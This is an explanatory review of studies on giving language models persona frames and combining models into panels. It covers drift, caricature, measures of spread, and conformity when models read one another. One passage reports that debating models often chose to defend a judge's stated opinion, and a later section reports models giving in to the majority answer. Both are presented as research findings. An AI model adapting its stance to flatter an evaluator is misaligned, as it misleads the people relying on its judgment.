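All these tests compare a model with and without one role. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, instead tested many frames on the same interpretive task. Each item has an anchor story and two candidates, and the panel member decides which candidate is more similar to the anchor. Answers are scored against human judgments, and random guessing would score 50%.

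The study used 31 personas. Eighteen were practitioners, most with a particular approach to texts, such as a literary critic, a postcolonial critic, a psychoanalyst and a specialist in hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation). The other 13 were lay readers, including a taxi driver, a nurse, a retired office manager and a sixteenth-century pirate. Each persona ran on three open models, Qwen3-14B, Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-20b, and answered each of 200 development items ten times. Each persona had to list themes, key points and evidence for every story before scoring the two candidates.

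The frames changed accuracy only a little. Averaged over the three models, the best persona was the tour guide at 67.7% and the worst was the feminist literary critic at 63.6%. The choice of model mattered much more, with averages of 71.9% on Gemma and 57.0% on gpt-oss. The personas also mostly agreed with one another. For example, a pirate and a postcolonial critic running on the same model usually chose the same story. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the 31 personas scored 0.73 on Qwen, 0.72 on Gemma and 0.49 on gpt-oss. The benchmark's human annotators scored 0.33, but the comparison favours the personas because each one's ten answers were combined by a vote, which removed much of the random variation.

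The two groups differed in how their errors overlapped. The table uses each persona's combined vote across the three models, so its accuracies are higher than those above.

| | Practitioners | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one persona | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| Correlation between two personas' errors | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Chance that two personas are both wrong | 16.4% | 17.3% |
| Accuracy of the group's majority vote | 76.0% | 75.3% |
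| Gain from voting | 5.0 points | 3.6 points |

Practitioners did slightly worse alone but gained more from voting, presumably because their errors overlapped less. The advantage did not come from there being more practitioners, since random groups of 13 of them still averaged 75.8%.

However, the final lead of 0.7 points is between one and two items out of 200, and on Gemma the lay readers' vote won by 74.5% to 74.1%. A low error correlation can come from distinct readings or from partly random answers. The errors on gpt-oss, by far the weakest model, had the lowest correlations, at 0.21 for practitioners and 0.24 for lay readers.

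A vote over all 93 combinations of persona and model scored 75.8%. Upravitelev and colleagues compare this with 67.7% for the best single persona, but that figure includes the persona's results on the weakest model. On Gemma alone, the high school student persona scored 74.5%. The researchers also did not run the models without a persona, so the experiment cannot show whether 31 frames beat 31 answers to one plain prompt. On a separate test set of 400 items, the full vote scored 70.25%, enough for about 13th place among 47 teams. An eight-member panel that the researchers had picked for its 82.0% score on the development items scored 70.5% on the test set.

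### Wrong answers or missing readings

The two personas that read for gender, a feminist literary critic and a gender perspective analyst, were among the three least accurate. To find out why, Upravitelev and colleagues listed the words at least five times as frequent in these two personas' answers as in the rest, then checked for these words in the answers of the other 16 practitioners. Answers containing "female" were right 56.5% of the time, against 66.6% for those without it. For "gender roles" the figures were 42.0% and 66.2%. Lay readers showed the same pattern. For a few terms, answers containing the term were more accurate, as with "agency" (71.7% against 65.9%).

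One explanation is that attention to gender distracts the model from what makes two stories similar. Another is that it leads to valid readings that the answer key marks as wrong. Suppose the anchor story is about a woman who escapes a cruel husband by ship. In one candidate, a prisoner escapes by ship, and in the other, a woman stays and changes her marriage. A reader who compares plots will choose the prisoner, and a reader who compares the women's situations will choose the marriage, but the key can mark only one as right. Since human annotators often disagreed on these items, the key probably rejects some defensible readings.

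The stories themselves could also produce the pattern, as Upravitelev and colleagues acknowledge. Answers use the word "female" mostly when a story has women in it, and those items may be harder. The correlations are tiny, none stronger than 0.046 among the other practitioners, and many answers concern the same stories. The term "objectification" appeared in 81 answers, of which only 13.6% were right, and all 81 could come from one item because these 16 personas gave 480 answers to each. Accuracy scores alone cannot show which explanation is right. Human readers, including feminist critics, would have to go through the disputed items and say which choices they could defend.

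Kommers and colleagues argue that for interpretive tasks, evaluators should ask whether a reading is appropriate within its own framework. By that standard, the feminist critic would fail only if it misread a story or drew a conclusion that a feminist reading does not support.

### Arguing against the model's own view

A frame may also require a model to defend a position it would not otherwise take. Here, a model's own view means the answer it gives consistently without a frame, and does not imply that the model believes anything. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models about 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, five times each and then in different words. They kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer after the rewording. The models then debated one another, arguing both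 sides, and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners.

All four debaters were more successful when the assigned side matched their own view. But in a second test, GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model for and against that model's view. Without knowing which was which, it rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. In those arguments, the models also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. Carro and colleagues point out that lying takes effort for people and often leads them to tell more elaborate stories, though they doubt that this carries over to AI.

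The judge's preference for one side may explain the first result. When the debaters wrote simultaneously, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whoever was arguing. If it favored the same side as the debaters, the side that matched their views would win more often even if they argued both sides equally well. Nobody measured the judge's view, and no humans judged the debates. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can write good arguments against their own views than that those arguments are less persuasive.

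When the prompt described a judge with the opposite opinion, the models also often chose to defend the judge's side. Without such a description, they rarely chose to argue against their own opinion. If the city wants one member to argue for the buses and another for the vans, it should assign the sides itself and leave the councillor's opinions out of the prompts.

### Drifting back to the default

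A member can start in its frame and lose it later. In an early study, *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues gave models the life stories of 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. After every round, each member rated the seriousness of the issue from 0 to 10, and the software kept these ratings out of the transcript. One extra member, prompted only with "You are an American", represented the model's default position.

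The partisans moved towards this default. On three of the four topics, it was closer to the Democrats, so the Republicans moved furthest. The partisans still drifted when the researchers removed the default member, and even when Republicans talked only to Republicans, although people in like-minded groups tend to become more extreme. Taubenfeld and colleagues then trained a model further on answers written from a Republican standpoint. The members' prompts contained the same life stories, but all their ratings now shifted in a Republican direction. This is good evidence that the underlying model determines where members drift. But the members were always reading someone else's arguments, so the study cannot show what a member would do alone. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) has the same limitation. In that study, a Republican member moved towards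 neutral while the Democrat did not move.

In *Persistent Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested how well models keep a persona without a second debater. They gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the office manager Michael Scott, and sent each more than 100 scripted messages. The answers gradually lost the character's knowledge and style, and the models slipped out of character more often. This happened faster when the messages asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe, than when they asked about the character's life. On a personality questionnaire, the models' scores moved from the character's towards those of the same model without a persona. A panel member can therefore lose its frame even when nobody argues against it. However, the personas were personalities rather than policy positions,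 so the result does not show that a model assigned to be a budget officer would change its vote.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes two possible causes of drift. The opening instructions may lose influence as the conversation grows, and training that rewards agreeable answers may pull a model away from unpopular standpoints. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 models with no assigned role through long programming sessions and found that drift changed their identity and tone but barely affected their answers to factual questions.

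The default can also shift during a conversation. The models in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) kept their usual assistant persona when discussing coding and writing, but drifted away from it when discussing emotional problems or the nature of AI. A panel that only needs parallel answers can avoid most of this drift, because each member answers once from a fresh prompt. In a debate, members also influence one another, which adds to any drift they would show alone.

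### Caricature

Frames can move a stated opinion. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 200,000 personas on seven open models with a political questionnaire, and the larger models' answers shifted more widely. Partisan frames can also change which arguments a model accepts. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models without a political persona generally did not endorse messages that used persuasion techniques. With a left- or right-leaning persona, their endorsements became more polarised, particularly for those messages.

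An assigned frame may move a model's opinion too far. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from real people's answers to a large American election survey, then asked the personas how warmly they felt towards each party on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap between the personas' ratings of their own party and the other party was 15 points wider than among the people they represented. Almost all the personas gave their own party every good trait on the list and the opposing party every bad one. The personas had not yet communicated with one another, so influence between them cannot explain the exaggeration.

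Michailidis and colleagues then removed statements from the prompts to see which ones were responsible. The prompts said that a persona hated any person or group the respondent had rated at 10 or below, and loved any rated at 90 or above. Without these lines, the gap in warmth fell to the level found in the survey. The personas' judgments of character softened only when the researchers also removed the line naming the persona's party. But the personas' feelings were then less partisan than those of the real respondents, so no version of the prompt got everything right.

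A possible reason is that a survey records an opinion on every topic, including those the respondent never thinks about, and the model treats each opinion in its prompt as an instruction to follow throughout. Similarly, if the prompt for the bus panel's disabled passenger mentions in passing that she distrusts the council, the model may repeat in every paragraph a complaint that a real passenger would make once.

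Caricature is stronger for some groups than for others. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared how five models described themselves when they played people of different backgrounds. The self-descriptions for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas used more words that mark a group as distinct, and varied less, than those for other ethnic groups. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models sometimes expressed the position that people associate with the persona's demographic group instead of the one in the prompt.

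### Missing considerations or a stereotype

The main argument for frames is that they bring out considerations that a default answer omits. Kommers and colleagues add that an unframed answer also has a perspective, which the reader cannot see, so a labeled one is better. The argument against frames is that a model told to read as a disabled passenger has only text about disabled people to draw on, much of it written by people who are not disabled, and may produce a stereotype of how disabled people read.

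The evidence for the two arguments comes mostly from different kinds of frame. Ji and colleagues measured gains in depth from roles that users had chosen for a task, and the practitioners with less correlated errors mostly had a way of working with texts. Caricature appeared in frames that described who someone is, such as a party supporter or a member of an ethnic group. A frame that names a task or a method therefore looks safer than one that names an identity, although no study cited here compares the two on the same question. The city could replace "You are a disabled passenger" with an instruction to work out how the proposal would affect someone who uses a wheelchair, someone who cannot see a phone screen and someone who cannot wait outdoors for long.

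None of these studies compared framed answers with what people in the role would say about the same document. The city could do this on a small scale by asking the unframed model to list everything a first answer might overlook, showing the same proposal to a few disabled passengers, and comparing both sets of points with the framed answer. If the framed answer includes points that the passengers raise and the unframed list lacks, the frame has added something. If the unframed list already includes those points, the city can get them without a persona.

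## How frames and choice of model spread a panel's positions

Frames can change every member's answer without making the members disagree. If each frame makes the vans look a little worse, all the members rate them lower and still agree. Anyone who uses a panel to map the positions on a contested question therefore has to measure how much the members disagree, and then find out whether the disagreement comes from the frames or from the models. A city can learn something about budget officers and passengers from a disagreement that their frames produce, but a disagreement between models mostly reflects how different companies trained them.

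### Measuring spread

Suppose the bus panel has seven members. Each scores the vans from 0 to 10 and then picks one of three options: keep the buses, combine buses with vans, or switch to vans. The scores are 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The four lowest scorers choose the buses, the next two choose the combination, and the highest scorer chooses the vans.

Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean:

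*s*² = (1/*N*) Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

The mean is 4 and the squared distances add up to 48, so the variance is 48/7, or about 6.9. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) uses variance to compare the same members talking to one another and working alone.

Entropy ignores the scores and uses only the chosen options. If *p*ₖ is the share of members who choose option *k*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

For shares of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, this gives 1.38 bits.

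Concentration is simpler still. The most popular option has four of the seven votes, or 57%. Sela rescales this figure so that a perfectly even split would score 0% and a unanimous vote 100%. With *N* members, *K* options and *v* votes for the most popular option, the rescaled concentration is

*C* = (*v* − *N*/*K*) / (*N* − *N*/*K*)

For the bus panel it is 36%. The formula printed in the paper rounds *N*/*K* down, but the reported values match it only without the rounding. Seven votes cannot divide evenly among three options, so the lowest possible value is 14.3%.

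| Votes | Share of the top option | Rescaled concentration | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2–2 | 42.9% | 14.3% | 1.56 |
| 4–2–1 | 57.1% | 35.7% | 1.38 |
| 5–1–1 | 71.4% | 57.1% | 1.15 |
| 6–1–0 | 85.7% | 78.6% | 0.59 |
| 7–0–0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A panel split into two opposed camps looks very diverse by variance but fairly uniform by entropy. If four members score the vans at 1 and three score them at 9, the variance more than doubles, to 15.7. But entropy falls to 0.99 bits because nobody now chooses the combination, and the top option still has four votes.

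None of these measures distinguishes disagreement from noise. If seven members each picked one of the three options at random, their rescaled concentration would average 28.8%. A panel that scores close to this may have members with firm, different positions, or members that would answer differently if asked again.

### Separating frames from models

To find out where spread comes from, a researcher can run every model under every frame. Suppose three models score the vans under three frames:

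| | Disabled passenger | Engineer | Budget officer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Model B | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Model C | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Mean | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The overall mean is 5, and the nine scores' squared distances from it add up to 60, the total sum of squares. One frame's mean is 3 below the overall mean, one equals it and one is 3 above. Each frame covers three scores, so frames account for 3 × (9 + 0 + 9) = 54. The model means are 0, 1 and 1 away from the overall mean, and each model also covers three scores, so models account for 3 × (0 + 1 + 1) = 6. Frames therefore account for 54 of the 60, or 90% of the variation in this grid.

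That percentage applies only to these three frames and these three models. If the city replaced the passenger and the budget officer with two more engineers, the frames' share would shrink, even with the same models. The calculation also doesn't measure how well a member interprets its frame. A crude stereotype of a passenger who hates vans adds as much to the frames' share as an accurate portrait.

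The two parts add up to exactly 60 because all three models respond to the frames in the same way, which real models may not do. If the rows were (2, 5, 8), (5, 5, 5) and (8, 5, 2), every frame and every model would have a mean of 5, so neither would have any effect on average. The sum of squares would be 36, all of it from differences in how the models respond to the frames, which statisticians call an interaction. With one answer per cell, an interaction can't be distinguished from random variation, so each cell needs several runs.

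A mixed panel that gives each frame a different model uses three of the nine cells, and its spread depends on which three. In the first grid, a same-model panel has a variance of 6 whichever model runs it. Pairing the passenger with model C, the engineer with A and the budget officer with B gives scores of 1, 5 and 9 and a variance of 10.7. Swapping B and C gives scores of 3, 5 and 7 and a variance of 2.7. The average variance over all six possible pairings is 6.7, so mixing these models adds little spread on average.

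### Experiments that cross the two

Few researchers fill in such a grid. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) does so for a simulated social network, rotating open models across personas taken from Moltbook, a site where AI agents post. The number of comments a post received depended more on the model than on the persona, and the gap grew with the number of models. With two models in the network, the model explained 10.2% of the variance and the persona 8.6%. With four, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%.

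These shares also depend on which models are included. When Roytburg and Ippolito left out every three-model run that included gpt-oss-20b, the model whose posts drew the most comments, the share due to the choice of model fell from 15.6% to 9.3%. Comment counts also don't measure the positions that models hold.

In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) paired each of nine models with each of five personality profiles and asked for ranked lists of ideas in reply to 100 open-ended prompts. From the ideas alone, a simple classifier identified the model 87.7% of the time. It identified the profile only 32.3% of the time, against 20% for guessing, even when it compared only answers from the same model. The model therefore strongly influences which ideas come up. But members with different ideas can still take the same position. For example, two members could list quite different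 worries about the vans and both vote for the buses.

Moral judgments are closer to positions. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026), roles shifted the ratings of contestable acts, but ratings of killing stayed near the top of the scale under nearly every role. The effect of the judge role depended heavily on the model, an interaction like the one in the second grid.

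*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 15 models on a moral questionnaire. Personas shifted the models' answers by similar amounts, with a standard deviation between models of about 13% of the mean. The models differed far more in how steadily they answered when the same persona repeated the questionnaire. The standard deviation for steadiness was about 152% of the mean, and Claude models were by far the steadiest. So a panel can look more diverse on one model than on another just because the first model's answers are less stable.

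### Giving each value its own model

Sela tested whether mixing models could prevent artificial consensus among members with different values. Each of the 120 deliberations began with a debate among three members called champions. Each champion wrote a case for one policy option, criticised the other two cases and answered criticism of its own. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and ranked the options, without seeing one another's answers. Each evaluator's frame was a value. For three, it was security, and the other four had risk tolerance, pragmatism, simplicity and performance.

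One policy question was how child welfare services should balance keeping families together with keeping children safe. The options were an intensive programme with small caseloads and frequent home visits, placement outside the home, and standard practice with large caseloads. The intensive programme offers families the most and was the obvious favourite. The other question was how cities should respond to unaffordable housing. The options were rent control, deregulation of building, and public housing funded by new taxes.

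For each question, Sela ran 25 deliberations in which Mistral-7B played every champion and evaluator, and 35 in which each evaluator ran on a different model. All seven models had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, so they are small enough to run on a home computer. The last column of the table gives the mixed panels' results after reweighting.

| | Same-model | Mixed | Mixed, weighted |
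|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare: concentration | 70.9% | 46.1% | 40.8% |
| Child welfare: entropy (bits) | 0.74 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| Housing: concentration | 46.0% | 22.9% | 26.6% |
| Housing: entropy (bits) | 1.04 | 1.43 | 1.36 |

Mixing the models cut the average size of the largest group voting the same way from 5.6 to 4.5 of the seven evaluators on child welfare, and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing. On child welfare, the intensive programme won all 25 single-model deliberations and 32 of the 35 mixed ones. On housing, public housing won 23 of the 25 single-model deliberations but only 12 of the 35 mixed ones. Rent control won 15 of the mixed deliberations, deregulation won 3, and 5 ended in a tie.

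A concentration of 22.9% is lower than random voting would produce, but the evaluators did not vote at random. The pragmatist chose public housing in 91% of the mixed deliberations, and the evaluators for performance and risk tolerance each chose deregulation in 74%. The panel's winner varied between runs even though these individual positions were fairly stable. The winner of a single run would therefore have been of little use, and a record of which value favoured which option would have been more informative.

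### Faithful members and diverse votes

A member can add to the spread by ignoring its frame. Sela therefore wanted to know whether each evaluator's reasoning followed from its value, and first tried to make the evaluators correct themselves. When they read summaries of everyone else's criticisms, they switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, often one that no evaluator had chosen before. Showing each evaluator only the criticism from an opposing value did not help, since a single counterargument was enough to make it abandon its position, and a second round made the results worse. In the third design, evaluators reread their own reasoning and looked for inconsistencies with their value, but no votes changed in ten runs. Sela concludes that models of this size either keep or abandon a position entirely, and cannot consider an objection and then reject it.

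The final design left the evaluators unchanged and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, check their reasoning. Claude received a value's name and definition and an evaluator's reasoning, but not the votes or the debate. It returned a coherence score from 0 to 1 for how well the reasoning followed from the value. Scores from GPT-5.2 on a sample of the same texts correlated with Claude's at 0.74 for child welfare and 0.88 for housing. Both judges may still have rewarded vocabulary. A security evaluator who supports a "stable" and "proven" programme easily sounds faithful to the value, as Sela acknowledges, while one who supports deregulation has to argue for the connection.

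Sela then recounted the rankings, giving two points for a first choice and one for a second, and multiplied each evaluator's points by its coherence score. On child welfare, this reduced concentration because the pragmatist, which chose the favourite in 94% of the mixed deliberations, had a coherence score of only 0.59. On housing, weighting increased concentration because the most coherent evaluators, those for performance (0.95) and risk tolerance (0.86), usually agreed on deregulation. The least coherent, those for pragmatism (0.63) and simplicity (0.61), usually chose public housing and rent control.

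Suppose one of the security evaluators, whose scores average 0.72, joins the two in favour of deregulation. The other two security evaluators and the simplicity evaluator choose rent control, and the pragmatist chooses public housing. Deregulation and rent control then each have three of the seven votes, or 43%. After weighting, deregulation has 49% and rent control has 39%.

This does not happen with every vote. If all seven evaluators make the usual choice for their value, rent control gets four votes, and weighting lowers its share from 57% to 53%. The increase on housing therefore probably came mostly from close votes, where almost any unequal weights put one option ahead. Weighting changed the winner in 19 of 35 deliberations on this question, so close votes were common.

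Faithfulness and diversity conflict whenever the members that reason best agree with each other. Weighting members by coherence then gives some values more influence because better models were assigned to them, and that is no reason for a city to care more about performance than about simplicity. Without weighting, a member that no longer follows its frame counts as much as one that represents its frame well. Sela recommends reporting both the weighted and unweighted counts and treating a large gap between them as a sign that the panel represents some values poorly.

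Sela also listed six pairs of values that ought to conflict, such as security and risk tolerance. A pair counted as trustworthy if both evaluators reasoned coherently, whether or not they disagreed. The trustworthy share was 55.2% on child welfare and 44.8% on housing. On each question, the evaluators were both coherent and disagreed in only 34.3% of cases. In the other trustworthy cases, they agreed. Three of the six pairs include creativity, a value that no evaluator held. A tie in the software's settings gave the intended evaluator risk tolerance instead, so these three pairs used a stand-in.

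### What lowered the concentration?

Sela attributes the drop to the mixture of models, but the experiment changed several things at once. The only same-model baseline used Mistral-7B. In the mixed panels, Mistral-7B played the pragmatist and nearly always chose the intensive programme and public housing, which also dominated the same-model panels. Its reasoning was also among the least coherent. Perhaps Mistral-7B tends to choose these options largely regardless of its frame. Seven copies of Gemma2-9B, whose reasoning as a security evaluator scored about 0.97 on child welfare, might have been as diverse as the mixed panel.

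Sela also matched the models to their values deliberately. Each model first answered policy prompts under every value, and each role generally went to the model that used the most words typical of its value, such as "safety" or "efficiency". This matching may have spread the models' positions, as the pairing in the bus panel spread its scores to 1, 5 and 9. The models that used more of a value's vocabulary later tended to reason less coherently from it, which is some evidence against this explanation, though a model can vote distinctively without reasoning well.

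Mixing the evaluators also meant mixing the champions, so the two kinds of panel read different debates. More varied arguments could have caused some of the extra disagreement.

The three evaluators with the security frame provide the best evidence that the choice of model matters, because they had the same value and read the same debates. On child welfare, Gemma2-9B consistently voted for established methods, while Qwen2.5-Coder often drifted into reasoning about performance. But part of that difference was Qwen2.5-Coder's failure to follow its frame, which raises the spread without representing security any better. Sela scored coherence only in the mixed panels, so it is unknown whether they followed their frames more or less faithfully than the same-model panels.

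A better test would need only 35 answers per debate. All seven models could read the same debate and rank the options under each of the five values. Because the evaluators never read one another's answers, a researcher could combine these rankings into every same-model panel and every possible mixture, and see how often a random mixture beats a single-model panel.

### Why mixing may fail in a debate

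Sela argues that mixing reduces agreement only on contested questions, because evidence leads all models towards the same answer when a question has a correct one. The paper cites a debate system by Zhou and Chen as evidence that mixed members still converge on tasks with a correct answer. Their abstract reports that members with different roles gained 4 to 6 points of accuracy over standard debate, but it does not mention convergence.

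*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) offers more direct evidence. Its mixed teams had ten members, five on each of two models, and debated questions with correct answers for three rounds. By the last round, members of these teams gave in to the most common answer at rates of 64.6% to 85.0%, similar to those in same-model teams. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team was also less accurate than a same-model team using the better of its two models.

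Unlike Sela's evaluators, however, these members read one another's answers. Either this difference in procedure or the difference in the type of question could therefore explain the contrast.

Evidence from conversations without a correct answer suggests that the procedure affects how much models' positions vary. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let models talk freely for hundreds of rounds and found that their vocabulary kept growing while the range of meanings stayed narrow. Combining models from different families did not reliably widen that range. The conversations had no set topic, so this is weak evidence about panels that answer policy questions, but it counts against the idea that mixing models preserves variety whenever there is no right answer.

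El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, found that members of mixed-model groups behaved less alike than members of same-model groups, even when they talked to one another. Judges coded the messages of groups of seven for six kinds of behaviour. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles, average similarity between members was 0.56 in mixed groups and 0.85 in same-model groups. When members could see which models they were talking to, similarity in mixed groups rose to 0.77. This supports hiding the models' names, but members can behave differently in a conversation and still take the same position.

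### Stronger models

Larger models may need frames more, because their default values are so similar. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models from American and Chinese companies 3,000 everyday dilemmas in which each possible action expressed a different value, and recorded how often each model chose each value. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, while profiles for 47 people had correlations between pairs from −0.79 to 0.98.

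The contrast is smaller than it looks, because each person answered about 110 items and most models answered thousands, so chance affected the human profiles much more. Two models with the same overall profile can also choose differently on a particular dilemma. Still, a city that adds a second company's model hoping for different values should not expect much difference.

The same models can represent a value when a prompt names it. Huang and colleagues told four of them to pick the action that best fitted a given value, and they did so 88.7% of the time. Accuracy fell when the models were told to act as a person who held the value. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9% on average. Telling a member to rank the bus options by safety may therefore work slightly better than telling it to be someone who cares about safety.

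Short frames seem enough to widen the range of opinions. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) asked seven models 100 open-ended questions and measured how much the opinions in their answers differed in meaning. Most of the increase in variety came from one sentence naming an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher." Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not consistently help, and it reduced variety on three models. Raising the temperature or asking for diverse perspectives had almost no effect. Yao ran each model separately, so the experiment does not show what mixing models would add. Voicing more opinions also does not always lead to different conclusions.

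*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) is the closest test of positions with leading models. Groups of five discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. Each member rated a list of statements and ranked the policies before and after the discussion. Flechtner measured spread as the average distance between two members' survey answers. Before any discussion, the spread was about 6.5 for the groups of models overall, 9.5 for groups that mixed model families, and 18.8 for the people in the assemblies. In a pilot of 60 deliberations with two models and three topics, giving each member a profile of values raised the spread from about 7.5 to 27.7.

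Frames thus added about 20 points and mixing about 3, which seems to reverse Sela's result. Both results can be right. Sela measured what mixing adds when members already have frames, and used small models, at least some of which followed their frames poorly. Flechtner tested mixing and frames separately, on models that follow instructions much better.

The 20 points probably overstate the effect of frames on positions. Flechtner built the profiles from clusters of real participants' answers to the survey statements, and the members then rated those same statements, so they could differ widely just by repeating their prompts. The profiles did not mention the policy rankings, but the measure combines rankings and ratings into a single distance. The spread was also nearly 50% larger than that of the human assemblies, which suggests caricature, as with the simulated voters who disliked the other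 party more than real voters did. To see how far the frames moved the members' positions, one would have to measure the spread of the policy rankings alone.

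## What happens when the models read one another

Flechtner measured the spread of positions before any discussion, and Sela's evaluators never read one another's rankings. In a debate, members read one another's answers, and many then change their own. But a model may also change its answer simply because someone asks it again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o and followed up on 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed. Copies that had to reconsider without seeing any other answer changed their own in 37% of cases.

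To measure the effect of models reading one another's answers, a researcher needs a solo control, in which the same models continue for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' answers. Many researchers run debate studies without this control, so they count every change of answer as an effect of the debate.

### Assigned opinions in groups of 25

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues used a solo control on questions without a correct answer. Each group had 25 members, all copies of one small open model (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B). The topics were abortion, climate policy, immigration, and whether a country's politics should move left or right. Each member's prompt gave it a role, such as nurse or accountant, and an initial belief on a seven-point scale from strongly against (−1) to strongly for (+1). Twelve members started on each side and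 one started neutral. About half were also told that, like people, they find it easier to believe information that supports their views.

The discussion lasted ten rounds. In the first, each member argued for its assigned stance. In each later round, it read its own last message and those of other members, then wrote two or three sentences on its "honest belief". In some groups each member read all the others, and in other groups it read six or seven on average. The solo control started from the same first messages, but afterwards each member saw only its own. Another model, Gemma 2 9B, placed every message on the scale without being shown who had written it. A human annotator labelled 1,473 of the messages, and the model's label was within one step of the human's for 92.5% of them.

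| | Variance, round 1 | Variance, round 10 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo control | 0.573 | 0.324 | 44% |
| Ring of neighbours with a few shortcuts | 0.573 | 0.165 | 70% |
| Two loosely linked blocks | 0.573 | 0.097 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.573 | 0.075 | 86% |

Of the 108 groups, 98 ended with less variance than their solo control. Variance also fell by 44% among members working alone, a drop the researchers would have attributed to discussion if they had not run the control. Nearly all of that drop came between the first and second rounds. Part of it may come from the prompts, because only the first one told members to match the strength of their wording to their stance. After the second round, the groups kept losing variance while the solo members hardly changed.

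On average, members took more extreme stances after reading one another. Their average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78, while it fell to 0.60 in the solo control. If members had averaged what they read, a group with twelve members on each side would have ended near neutral. In 53 groups, every member that still held a stance ended on the same side, and in 21 of these all 25 members ended at the same extreme. Only two groups finished with at least seven firm members on each side.

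The pattern of who read whom made less difference. Groups in which everyone read everyone lost more variance than groups arranged in a ring, but their members also read four times as many messages, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the network's shape from the effect of the amount of reading. Chance also affected the results. Fadel and colleagues ran each combination of model, topic and network three times with different random starts, and all three runs ended in the same kind of final state in only 8 of 36 combinations. A city that got a unanimous answer from one such discussion about its buses might get a divided one if it ran the discussion again.

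### Three remedies

Fadel and colleagues tried three changes to the procedure, each aimed at a different cause of the loss.

Private Anchor separates what a member says in public from what it says in private. The member writes a private reply that nobody else reads, then a public one. The software keeps a hidden reference point, the anchor, which mixes the member's private stance *y* with the average public stance *q* of those it reads:

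*A* = α*y* + (1 − α)*q*

The weight α lies between 0.75 and 0.95. If a member privately leans in favour (+0.33), the others average −0.67 and α is 0.85, the anchor is 0.18. When the member's next private reply departs from the anchor, a judge model decides whether the member gave a reason or merely followed the group, and the software excludes moves that merely followed the group from the anchor. If many of the others have just moved in one direction to follow the group, α rises to its maximum. The public prompt includes α as a percentage, with an instruction to rely that much on the member's own view.

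Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate (OBMRD) changes how each member reads the others' messages. The software removes names, merges near-duplicates, sorts the remaining messages by side and adds a note that the number of arguments is not a reason to favor a side. If a side has shrunk to 30% or less, the software shows its recent messages again. The member then answers twice, once with each side's arguments first. Its stance changes only if both answers move it in the same direction, and then only by the smaller of the two moves. A member whose stance hasn't changed for two rounds has to answer a devil's advocate.

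Role-Grounding Reasoning is much simpler. Each member starts its reply with an observation from its role's daily life and has to reason from it, and the prompt rules out agreement as a reason.

| | Variance, round 10 | Groups that kept more variance than without the remedy | Average round by which variance had halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.113 | | 2.8 |
| Private Anchor (public replies) | 0.179 | 65 of 108 | 3.9 |
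| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 0.187 | 74 of 108 | 3.6 |
| OBMRD | 0.226 | 84 of 108 | 4.0 |

All three remedies helped, but none kept as much variance as the solo members, who ended at 0.324. They mostly postponed the loss by about a round. Fadel and colleagues suggest that the remedies weaken the pull of the group in each round without removing it. If reading the others destroys half the variance in each round, and a remedy reduces this loss to 30%, the group has 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of its variance left after two rounds. That is about as much as it would have had after one round without the remedy. Limiting the number of rounds would therefore make the remedies more useful.

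OBMRD's advantage was as large in the tenth round as in the second, so it did more than delay the problem. It left no group unanimous at an extreme and reduced the number of one-sided groups from 32 to 5. But its rule for accepting changes makes it hard for any argument, good or bad, to change a member's position, and nobody measured the quality of the arguments. OBMRD and Private Anchor also both use the scoring model inside the procedure, so the scores are not an independent check on either.

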